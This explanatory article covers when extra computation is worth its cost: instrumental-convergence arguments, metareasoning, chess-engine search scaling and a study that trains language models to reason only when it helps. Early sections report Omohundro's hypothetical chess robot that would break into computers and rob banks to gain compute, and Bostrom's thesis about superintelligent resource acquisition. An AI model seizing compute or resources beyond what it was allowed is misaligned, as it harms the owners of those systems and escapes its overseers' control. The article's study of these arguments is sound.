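# Diminishing returns to deliberation and the incentive to acquire compute

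## Why would an agent want more computing power?

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. Choosing well usually takes calculation, which requires computing power, so an agent that could get more computing power seems to have a reason to do so. The strength of that reason depends on how much the extra calculation improves the agent's choices and on what the agent must give up to get the computing power.

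A chess program that runs on one computer and has five minutes for each move chooses its moves by search. It tries its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on until time runs out. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and plays the move that does best against the strongest replies it found. With a second, identical computer, the program can examine up to twice as many positions in the same five minutes, and now and then it will find a good move that it would have missed. The program does better to take the second machine if it is free, but whether it should is much less obvious if the machine costs money or if the only way to get it is to break into somebody's network.

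An ordinary chess program does not face this choice, because its goal has meaning only among the moves it searches, and getting hardware is not one of them. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, raises this point as an objection to the whole line of argument. The program in the example must therefore have some model of the world beyond the board and be able to take actions that change the hardware it runs on.

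Compute means computing power, measured either as the operations a machine performs or as the hardware that performs them. Deliberation is the computation an agent does to choose an action before taking it. When a program plays a board game, its search for a move is deliberation, but the computation that draws the board on a screen is not. A bounded agent pursues its goals with limited time, memory and compute. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they have.

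Every real agent is bounded, because the work of finding the best action by brute force grows exponentially with the number of times the agent acts. In his lecture slides *Minds Making Minds*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2011) considers an agent that acts N times, with A possible actions and S possible observations each time. Weighing every sequence of actions against every sequence of observations takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps. With ten actions, ten observations and ten moments of choice, that is about 10^21 steps, and an eleventh moment of choice multiplies the work by roughly another hundred. A perfectly rational agent would gain nothing from computing, because it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Omohundro likewise says that every limited AI will want self-improvement, while fully rational systems "have no need" of it.

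### Two arguments that compute is useful

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. The best-known early argument that compute is an instrumental goal for AI systems comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The two relevant here are the drives to improve oneself and to acquire resources.

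In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) argues that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changes to its own software and hardware. Unlike most actions, a change such as a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves performance in every later decision, so the system has a strong reason to self-improve. Omohundro also argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy, and computing uses all four.

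Omohundro's standard example is also a chess player, a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players (Omohundro 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). The robot needs computational resources to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both. In Omohundro's example, it would even break into computers and rob banks, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

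The same essay treats the acquisition of resources separately from their efficient use. A robot that rewrites its search algorithm to examine twice as many positions per second gains about as much as one that doubles its hardware, and it has to find and install the improvement only once. Omohundro also proposes a resource balance principle, under which an agent has divided a resource well among its parts when each part would contribute the same amount to the goal if it received a little more. The comparison is between marginal returns, meaning the extra benefit from one more unit rather than the total benefit of all the units. Suppose the robot has a hundred dollars left to spend. If a faster processor would win it one more game a year and a better library of openings would win it three, it should buy the library. Within Omohundro's own framework, an agent deciding whether to acquire compute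 therefore has to weigh it against everything else that would serve its goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalizes the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of situations and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom's list includes cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. More compute is one means of cognitive enhancement, alongside better algorithms and more knowledge. Compute also comes up under resource acquisition, since a superintelligence could use it to run faster and for longer.

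Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that an agent must resist, like hunger. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would normally speak of a drive to do it. People do it because it averts trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Such a reason is as strong as the trouble it averts or the benefit it brings, and it disappears when the benefit does. Later critics dispute how far the pattern of convergent goals holds. *AI prediction case study 5*, for example, counts the many humans who do not want to improve themselves as evidence against it.

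Bostrom attaches several qualifications to the claim about cognitive enhancement. One is that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. For example, a chess program that could get each move from a much stronger program would gain almost nothing from a second computer.

An agent may prefer to have less intelligence and knowledge, because they take time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to maintain. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The larva needs that part of its brain while it is looking for a rock, but once attached it benefits more from digesting the tissue than from maintaining it.

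Some enhancements would also be useless to the agent, even if they took no resources. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look attractive to it but together guarantee a loss. Making its beliefs consistent would protect the agent from this. Bostrom uses this well-known result to point out that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place and saves the effort of removing them. Similarly, when a chess player has only one legal move, no amount of search can improve the choice. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal of not knowing certain facts, or may do better in dealings with others if it stays ignorant of them.

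Bostrom assigns a "very high" instrumental value to cognitive enhancement only when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which could let it shape the future as it prefers. For agents in ordinary positions, the paper supports the weaker claim that cognitive enhancement will often have some instrumental value.

### From useful to worth the price

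The claim that compute is useful means only that the marginal return on compute is above zero. An agent that has to pay for compute also needs to know how large that return is. As an invented example, suppose the chess program plays one particular opponent for a prize of $1,000, with no draws, and each additional computer costs $50 to rent for the game.

| Computers | Chance of winning | Added by the last computer | Worth of the last computer, $1,000 prize | Worth of the last computer, $10,000 prize |
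|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60% | 10 points | $100 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 66% | 6 points | $60 | $600 |
| 4 | 70% | 4 points | $40 | $400 |
| 5 | 72% | 2 points | $20 | $200 |

The third column shows diminishing returns. Each added computer raises the chance of winning, but by less than the one before. For a $1,000 prize, the program should rent a second and a third computer but not a fourth, which would add $40 in expected winnings and cost $50. For a $10,000 prize, it should rent all four extra computers. For a $100 prize, it should rent none, since even the second computer would add only $10.

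Three quantities are at work in these answers. The first is the gain from more compute, here the rise in the chance of winning. The second is the cost of getting the compute. The third is the size of the stakes, meaning the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst results of the decision; in the example that is simply the prize. When a decision has only two possible results, the comparison is short:

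*Acquire the extra compute if (rise in the chance of the better result) × (stakes) > (cost).*

When a decision has many possible results, the expected result, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, replaces the chance of winning. The cost must be in the same units as the stakes, and converting it takes care for some agents. For example, a robot that values only winning chess games would value $50 only for the games it could win by spending the money another way.

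The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom mostly concern whether the first quantity, the gain from more compute, is positive, and they give good reason to think that it is for many goals. But whether an agent should buy more compute also depends on the size of the gain. With ordinary stakes and an ordinary price, a gain of ten percentage points would justify the purchase, while a gain of a thousandth of a point would not. The total value of compute also doesn't determine its marginal value. The chess program cannot play at all without its first computer, but this has no bearing on whether it should rent a fourth.

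The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Omohundro's slides illustrate this by plotting the utility an agent can achieve against its computational resources, along with the cost of those resources, for a simple environment and a complex one. In the simplest case, a creature finds food by moving left and gets a shock by moving right. Its best policy is always to move left, which takes no deliberation. Extra compute wouldn't improve its choice, so it would be worth nothing to the creature even if its life depended on the food. Chess is far more complex, and extra compute can improve a player's choice of move.

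Even a tiny gain can justify acquiring more compute if the cost is smaller still. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could go on acquiring resources indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, but his argument relies on the cost of acquisition falling as well.

### Thinking longer and acquiring more

An agent can deliberate more by thinking longer with the compute it already has or by acquiring more. If a game-playing program's search divides cleanly between machines, one computer searching for ten minutes will examine as many positions as two computers searching for five. But the first option uses more of the program's clock time, while the second requires money or other resources to acquire the hardware. These decisions differ enough that evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

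The two decisions also differ in timing. The program can decide how long to think about each move after seeing the position, so it can play an obvious recapture at once and save time for a difficult endgame. It must decide whether to buy a computer before it knows which positions will come up, but it can keep using the computer in later games. A computer that costs $2,000 and adds $100 to the expected winnings of each game pays for itself after twenty games, if the program plays that many and its opponents do not improve in the meantime. The decision to buy therefore depends on a forecast of many later decisions and their stakes.

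An agent can have a reason to think longer without having a reason to acquire more computing power. A correspondence player with three days for each move may have good reason to think for another hour but no reason to buy hardware. A program with a strict five-minute limit, however, may be able to search further only by getting more hardware. If a program regularly stops its search early because further search would not change its move, its present computer is already partly idle. A second computer would at most let it reach the same move sooner, which matters only if the time saved is useful.

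Whether to buy more computing power therefore depends partly on how the agent would use it. During a game, the agent must repeatedly choose between playing the best move found so far and searching a little longer, before it knows what the search would find.

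## How is the value of further thinking calculated?

In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should search the lines expected to improve its choice of move the most. The decision analyst James Matheson published much the same idea that year, adapting a theory of what a piece of information is worth to someone facing a decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the field back to these two proposals. Good also distinguished type I rationality, which means obeying the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort the reasoning takes, from type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account.

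In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, split the value of computing into the value of the result and the cost of getting it, such as the delay to a doctor who is waiting for a program's advice. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed a general theory of choosing single steps of reasoning, which they set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, for example deciding whether a chess move deserves more thought. The quantity at the centre of their theory is the value of computation:

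*Value of a computation = expected value of the action that will look best after it − value of the action that looks best now − cost of the computation.*

In symbols, for a computation c and possible actions a:

*V(c) = E[max U(a) after c] − max U(a) now − cost(c)*

U(a) is the agent's estimate of how good action a is, and "max" is the highest estimate. E is an average over the computation's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent takes the maximum separately for each possible result, because it will know the result by the time it acts. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes the ideal procedure in Russell and Wefald's book, which is to keep doing the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, then take the action that looks best.

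Often, the only drawback of further thinking is the time it takes. Russell and Wefald simplify by assuming that the drawback depends only on how long the computation lasts, which works for timed chess but less well in other settings. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a drone that must use power to hold its position while it plans, or else drift somewhere new and face a different problem.

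### A computation must be able to change the choice

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which it knows is worth 10, and action B, which it estimates is worth 9. A full analysis would reveal B's true value, which the agent expects to follow a bell curve centred on 9 with a standard deviation of 2.

If the analysis puts B anywhere below 10, the agent takes A, exactly as it would have done without the analysis. It gains only if B comes out above 10, which has a probability of about 31%. In those cases B beats A by 1.28 on average, so the analysis is worth 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40, before its cost. The general formula is:

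*Gain = σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = (value of A − estimate of B) / σ*

Here σ is the standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve beyond z, which is the chance that B overtakes A. With B at 9, z is 0.5 and the formula gives 2 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.40. With B at 6, z is 2 and it gives 2 × (0.0540 − 2 × 0.0228), or about 0.017.

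| Estimate of B | Chance that B overtakes A | Gain from a full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 9 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 7 | 6.7% | 0.059 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 0.017 |

If doing the analysis lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, the agent should do it when B's estimate is 8 or more, but should take A immediately when the estimate is 6. The agent would learn just as much about B in both cases, but at 6 what it learned would almost never change its choice.

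The gain is largest when the two actions look equally good, as long as the agent is unsure about the value of at least one of them. If it knew both values exactly, σ would be zero and further analysis would be worthless, even if the choice were close. The gain also grows in proportion to the stakes, as it did with the chess program's prize.

Leaving aside the time and resources it uses, a computation cannot have negative value, because the agent can always keep its original choice. This holds only if the agent's estimates are right on average, and it fails for some real reasoners.

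### Performance profiles and when to stop

Few computations produce a full analysis in one step. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) analyzed a medical case where the answer improves gradually. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is put on it unnecessarily, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. If she needs it and treatment comes late, her heart may stop. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold.

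The program calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability and narrows them as it runs. On a computer of the time, the distance between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about 0.25. If the threshold is 0.4 and the bounds after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75, the ventilator is the right choice wherever the true probability lies between them, and more computing would only delay it. The full calculation, divided up in one way, had 144 parts that took about 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour in total. Horvitz and colleagues found that the probability could cross the decision threshold long before the calculation finished.

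A program of this kind is an anytime algorithm, a term from Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's 1988 work on planning. The agent can interrupt it at any moment and still get a usable answer, which tends to be better the longer the program has run. Horvitz had similarly pointed out that a partly sorted file can be quite useful, although standard analyses of algorithms treated an unfinished sort as worthless.

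A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of a decision for each amount of computation. An agent can use one to plan its thinking in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe how Boddy and Dean used these profiles to let an agent with several problems to solve divide its time among its decision procedures for the best overall result. Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory of these profiles with Russell, distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which need to know their time limit before they start and may return nothing useful if stopped early.

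For one decision with a smooth profile and diminishing returns, the agent should stop when the value of another second of thought falls to its cost. Suppose that the stakes are $100, each second costs $2, and the profile is 1 − e^(−t/10), where t is in seconds. Quality reaches 63% of its maximum after ten seconds and 86% after twenty. The gain from another second is $10 × e^(−t/10), which falls to $2 after about 16 seconds. Under this profile, higher stakes justify only slightly more thought. Doubling them to $200 moves the stopping point to about 23 seconds, and each further doubling adds about seven seconds.

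A profile describes the average run, but a particular run may go better or worse. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) therefore had the agent monitor its progress. At each check, the agent considers the quality of its current answer and how much answers of that quality usually improve with more time. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible moment, then gives the best policy for stopping. Because checks take time, the policy also covers how often to make them.

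### A model of a momentous decision

An informal model posted on a discussion forum applies the same reasoning to a decision that could determine everyone's future, such as whether to go ahead with a dangerous technology. The decision-maker wins an amount M if the decision is right and loses M if it is wrong. The chance of being right starts at 50% and rises towards a ceiling of 95%, covering half of the remaining distance every ten years. After t years of thought, it is:

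*p(t) = 0.95 − 0.45 × e^(−0.07t)*

In the simplest version, thinking costs only the thinker's salary. With a salary of $50,000 a year and an M of $1 million, the best time to stop is after 3.3 years. The next version replaces the salary with the cost of delay. The winnings would grow if the decision-maker had them to invest, so each year of thought sacrifices a year of growth. M now multiplies both the benefit of thinking and the cost of waiting, so it drops out of the calculation. The decision-maker should stop when:

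*2p′(t) = r(t) × (2p(t) − 1)*

The left side is the rate at which thinking improves the expected result, and r(t) is the growth rate. If growth is a constant 30% a year, the answer is 3.0 years.

In the final version, growth starts at 8% a year and accelerates until it becomes infinite after 22 years, so r(t) = 1.76 / (22 − t). Solving the equation numerically gives 6.77 years.

The best time to act depends heavily on the initial chance of being right. If that chance is 70% rather than 50%, the best time falls to about five months, and from 71% upwards the decision-maker should act at once. The speed of learning matters much less. Someone who starts at 50% and learns so slowly that a lifetime of thought would barely improve their odds should still think for almost eight years. This is because an even bet to win or lose M is worth nothing, so the decision-maker loses nothing by postponing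 it, and any improvement in the odds, however small, is an infinite proportional gain.

Accelerating growth shortens the calculated thinking time, which would be about nine years if growth stayed at 8% forever. It does so even though delay loses little while growth is still slow.

The assumption of equal gains and losses is the hardest to defend. After 6.77 years, the chance of being right is only 67%, so the model's best plan is to go ahead despite a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the loss were ten times as large as the gain, the decision-maker would need a 91% chance of being right to break even. Reaching that would take 34 years, longer than the whole period, so the best choice would be to decline the gamble. The model also treats growth as independent of the decision-maker, whereas the developer of a powerful technology partly causes it. The 6.77-year figure is therefore no guide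 to any real decision, though the comparison between how fast one learns and how fast delay becomes harmful applies more widely.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

An agent without a performance profile can calculate the value of the next computation by assuming it must act immediately afterwards. This one-step rule takes little computation, and Callaway, Gul and colleagues note in *Learning to select computations* that it is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The rule can perform very badly when returns rise before they fall.

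A chess player can choose between a safe move worth 10 and a sacrifice worth 16 if both of the opponent's possible defences fail and 0 otherwise. Each defence has an independent 50% chance of failing, so the sacrifice has an expected value of 4. Checking a defence reduces the player's payoff by 0.5. If the player checks one and finds that it fails, the expected value of the sacrifice rises to 8, which is still below 10. The player would choose the safe move whatever the check showed, so neither check is worth anything by itself. Under the one-step rule, the player makes the safe move immediately.

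Both checks together, however, give the player a one-in-four chance of finding a move worth 16, which is 6 more than the safe move, so the pair has an expected value of 1.5. The expected cost is 0.75, because the player needs the second check only if the first defence fails. A player who stops at once therefore gives up an expected net gain of 0.75.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best possible policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. In their tests, an agent chose among 25 options with unknown chances of success and could simulate any of them, with a penalty for each simulation. An agent using the one-step rule soon stopped because no single simulation could change its choice, even when the penalty was very small. They propose a "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers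 only one action at a time. An agent using it would find the sacrifice, since both checks concern the same move, and the rule clearly outperformed the others in the test.

The same paper shows that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (the most an agent could gain from learning the truth before it chooses) divided by the cost of one computation. In the earlier example with B at 9, perfect information is worth 0.40. If each computation costs 0.01, the agent should expect to do at most 40 of them.

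This limit applies to the average, and a single run can exceed it. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent simulates the second option until successes or failures have a clear lead. The two counts may become equal again and again, and each time the agent has the same reason to continue as it did at the start. It can therefore use more computation than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any step.

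Hay and colleagues also tried a related method in Go, on a 9×9 board. Their program estimated an upper bound on the value of each further simulated game, stopped when this bound fell below a set threshold, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version of the same program that used a standard search method. The benefit was largest with an intermediate number of simulations per move, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were too few, and the saved simulations added little when there were plenty.

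### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time and compute. An agent might therefore want to calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether the second calculation is, and so on without end.

Lin and colleagues formalized this regress by treating "keep planning" as one more action available to the agent and asking for the best mixture of planning and acting. Solving this larger problem is harder than solving the original one, though at most polynomially, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is a new problem of the same kind. Their construction may also require running the planner to the end to find out whether running it is worthwhile, which is too late to save any computation.

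Practical systems stop the regress by using very little computation at the top level. Lin and colleagues use a version of the one-step rule. At every step, the agent estimates how much one more round of planning would help, assuming that it will never plan again after that round. Horvitz suggests capping the share of resources that an agent may use for metareasoning. Horvitz and colleagues also propose analysing the reasoning methods in advance, while the computer is idle, and storing the results. The ventilator program can then look up how quickly its bounds usually narrow.

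Russell and others took a different approach, called bounded optimality, which Schut and Wooldridge review. A designer looks for the program that performs best on the available machine, counting the time the program spends thinking. As it runs, the program does not have to work out whether each step is worthwhile, so the regress does not arise within it.

An agent can also learn from experience when further thinking is worthwhile. The method of Callaway and colleagues uses the fact that the value of a computation, before subtracting a penalty for computing, usually lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Their program learns how to weight these two values and the penalty by trying different weights and keeping those that score highest. In tests on choices among two to five options, with at most 24 simulations and a wide range of penalties, it scored 0.654 on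 average, against 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A policy of always thinking as long as possible scored only 0.20, because it incurred the penalty for every simulation, whether or not the simulation helped.

### Training language models to think only when it helps

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues applied the learning approach to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They scored each chain by how much it raised the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (a short piece of text). The model wrote four chains for each training question. The researchers kept those that scored above the question's average, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times.

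The training set held 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The table compares the results with those of two other methods. One gives the untrained model a few worked examples in the prompt. The other, STaR, trains the model on chains of reasoning of any length that lead to correct answers.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
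| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut tokens by 23% to 42%, depending on the model and the method of comparison, with no loss of accuracy on these tasks. The smaller model also became better at judging when to reason. It wrote 145 tokens on questions it had needed reasoning to answer and 72 on questions it could answer directly. When prompted with worked examples instead, it wrote 210 and 170. The larger model mostly learned to write less on everything. The new reward shortened its reasoning on easy questions by 36% relative to hard ones, but STaR did the same.

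On a separate test covering subjects outside the training set, both models used about a third fewer tokens than with STaR. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5%, but the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%. Both models are small by current standards, and their reasoning chains are short, at a few hundred tokens.

The reward also differs from Russell and Wefald's formula. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90%, it earns a reward even though the model's preferred answer was already right. Under the formula, that extra confidence has no value to an agent that always gives its preferred answer. The experiment shows that penalizing length and rewarding usefulness can remove a lot of wasted reasoning, but it doesn't test the exact theory.

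### Do human chess players follow the rule?

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined 12.5 million games (519 million moves) played on the website Lichess in 2019. For each position, they ran the chess program Stockfish twice, once looking one step ahead and once searching to depth 15. They measured the benefit of computation as the difference in winning chances between the two recommended moves, as judged by the deep search, so the benefit was zero if both searches recommended the same move.

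Players spent longer on positions where the benefit was higher, in all eleven time limits studied. In one-minute games, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. The pattern was stronger among better players but weak overall. Within a game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

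A player cannot know the true benefit of thinking beforehand, so Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit. They gave each candidate move a bell curve centred on its shallow evaluation and averaged over the possible results, much as in the example of actions A and B. Players thought longer when this expected benefit was high, even in positions where the true benefit turned out to be zero. The theory predicts this, because a computation can be worth doing even if it confirms the original choice. However, the estimate relies on some information the player did not have, since the researchers used the deep search to set the width of each curve.

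The results are good evidence that people think longer about positions where thinking can change the move, but weaker evidence that they stop at the right time. Complicated positions may take longer to understand, whatever the player expects to gain. Players could also give the most time to the positions where thinking helps most and still spend too long on all of them.

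## How much stronger does a chess program get with each doubling of search?

Chess programmers have measured the benefit of extra search since the 1970s, usually by having two copies of one program play each other with unequal thinking time. The copy with more time nearly always scores higher, but its margin shrinks as both copies get more time. The amount of shrinkage is harder to determine, partly because strong programs draw so many games.

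### Ratings, plies and unequal matches

Programmers report these results in Elo, a rating scale for players on which a difference in points predicts the expected score between two of them. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The formula is:

*Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))*

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 52% |
| 70 points | 60% |
| 200 points | 76% |

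A gain of 70 points therefore raises a program's expected score against a previously equal opponent by about ten percentage points, the same increase as the second computer gives in the invented example of the $1,000 prize. Testers use the formula in reverse. They play a match and calculate the rating difference that would have predicted the score.

Search depth is measured in plies, and a ply is one move by one player. A chess position usually offers 20 to 40 legal moves, so trying them all would take 20 to 40 times as much work for each additional ply. Real programs skip most moves, either because they have already found a better one or because the move looks unpromising. The branching factor is the factor by which the work grows with each ply. It was about 5.5 for a typical program around 1980. The Stockfish project, which develops one of the strongest current programs, reports that version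 15.1 reduces it to about 1.5 in very deep searches by skipping more than 90% of the moves.

Two copies of one program judge positions by the same rules, so any difference in their results must come from the amount of search or from luck. In a match between two different programs, the result also depends on differences in their chess knowledge. Matches between copies also need no human players, so a tester can leave a computer to play thousands of games.

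### What one more ply adds

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson ran matches of this kind with Belle, a chess machine he had helped build. In each 20-game match, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. The four-ply copy took 16 of the 20 points from the three-ply copy, an advantage of 241 Elo. The five-ply copy took 14½ points from the four-ply copy, an advantage of 168 Elo. The average is about 200 Elo per ply, but 20 games is a very small sample. One more point in the first match would have raised the estimate for that match from 241 to 301.

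Thompson then matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other, again over 20 games each. Monty Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points to its rating. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings, so Newborn's rule implies about 250 points per ply. Belle's rating rose at about that rate from four to six plies, and more slowly beyond that.

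Ernst Heinz ran the experiment on a much larger scale with Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of its time. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reported on 17,150 games, and the completed experiment had 24,000, with 3,000 in each match. The sixth ply added 169 points and the twelfth added 84, about half as much. There were enough games to establish the decline with 95% confidence. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won less often, drew more often and lost about as often.

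The gain per ply can rise before it falls. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, gives results for Stockfish 9 and for ProDeo, an older type of program. ProDeo gained 429 points from its second ply, and the gain then mostly fell, to around 90 by the fifteenth. Stockfish 9 gained only 20 points from its third ply, but 254 from its ninth and around 30 from most plies beyond the twenty-third. Stockfish plays badly in a shallow search because it skips so many moves. ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four plies, but 30% when both searched twelve.

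The work needed to search one more ply also differs between programs. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, compared copies of Stockfish 17.1 limited by depth with copies limited by the number of positions they could examine. Searches of 10, 11 and 12 plies were about as strong as searches of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 positions, although the 12-ply copy was about 34 points weaker than the 32,768-position copy. Each extra ply therefore took roughly one doubling of work, compared with two and a half for Belle. For an agent that pays for compute, the gain per doubling is a more useful measure than the gain per ply.

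### What one more doubling adds

A 2013 test of the program Houdini 3 covers an unusually wide range. One copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other, starting at 4,000 against 2,000 and doubling both numbers until they reached about 4 million against 2 million. Here are six of the eleven matches:

| Positions per move, stronger copy | Gain from the last doubling | Expected score |
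|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 16,000 | 237 | 80% |
| 64,000 | 179 | 74% |
| 256,000 | 136 | 69% |
| 1 million | 115 | 66% |
| 4 million | 79 | 61% |

In a 2016 test of the program Komodo 9.3, described in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, each doubling of time added less strength than the one before. The tester started from ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move and doubled the time eight times, with 3,000 games per match. The gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points. In total, the eight doublings multiplied the time by 256 and added 766 points, 490 of which came from the first four.

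The Stockfish 9 figures in *Experiments* are similar but rougher. Giving one copy twice as much time as its opponent added 109 points when the opponent had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when the opponent had 20 minutes. The gain rose slightly, from 46 to 52 points, when the opponent's time went from five minutes to ten, but those matches had only 200 and 100 games, too few to show a real increase.

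Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, includes matches in which one copy had eight times as long as the other. When the copy with less time had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, the extra time added 218 points, give or take 16, or about 73 points for each of the three doublings. In faster games, starting from 10 seconds, combining two other matches gives an estimated gain of about 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

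In the same tests, the program gained 179 points in the 60-second games when it ran on eight processor threads (parallel streams of computation), compared with 218 when it had eight times as long to think. Eight times the hardware helps somewhat less than eight times the time because the threads duplicate some of each other's work.

By comparison, Stockfish 8's gain of only 14 points per doubling looks very low. It comes from a match of just 100 games between one copy with 90 seconds and another with 45. If the error over 1,000 games is about 16 points, the error over 100 is around 50, or perhaps 30 if most of the games are drawn. The true gain could easily have been 40 points, or nothing. Stockfish 9 gained 83 points at a roughly comparable speed, over 500 games. The Stockfish project recommends tens of thousands of games for measuring differences between top programs.

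### Draws and opening positions

From a balanced opening, the best programs now draw nearly all their games against opponents of similar strength, which compresses the differences between their ratings. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner was clearly the better player, but it scored 58.5%, which corresponds to a difference of only 60 Elo. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the difference would be 391 Elo.

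If two copies of a program both play perfectly, they will draw every game from a balanced opening, and more search will not raise either one's rating. Draws can also limit the rating gain when programs are imperfect. In the Stockfish 9 tests, the share of draws rose from 55% to 67% as the gain from doubling fell from 109 to 45 points. Some of the fall in rating gain could be due to the increase in draws rather than to extra time improving the moves less.

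Testers get round the problem by starting games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. Each program plays both sides, and the better one should win with the advantage and hold a draw without it. Stockfish's developers often use a set called UHO, from a package of "Anti Draw" openings by the tester Stefan Pohl.

The choice of openings has a very large effect. In one series of matches, each with more than 70,000 games, Stockfish 17 always had 60 seconds per game and the older Stockfish 14 had between 60 and 480. The project scored the matches in ordinary Elo and on a second scale, which ignores pairs of games from the same opening if the two programs scored the same across the pair. On the second scale, 100 points means that one program won ten times as many pairs as the other, with a pair counting double if the program won both games. The table shows how much Stockfish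 14 gained from each doubling of its time.

| Increase in time | Openings | Elo per doubling | Game-pair points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 240 seconds | Lopsided | 38 | 61 |
| 60 to 240 seconds | Ordinary | 26 | 52 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | Lopsided | 42 | 48 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | Ordinary | 12 | 53 |

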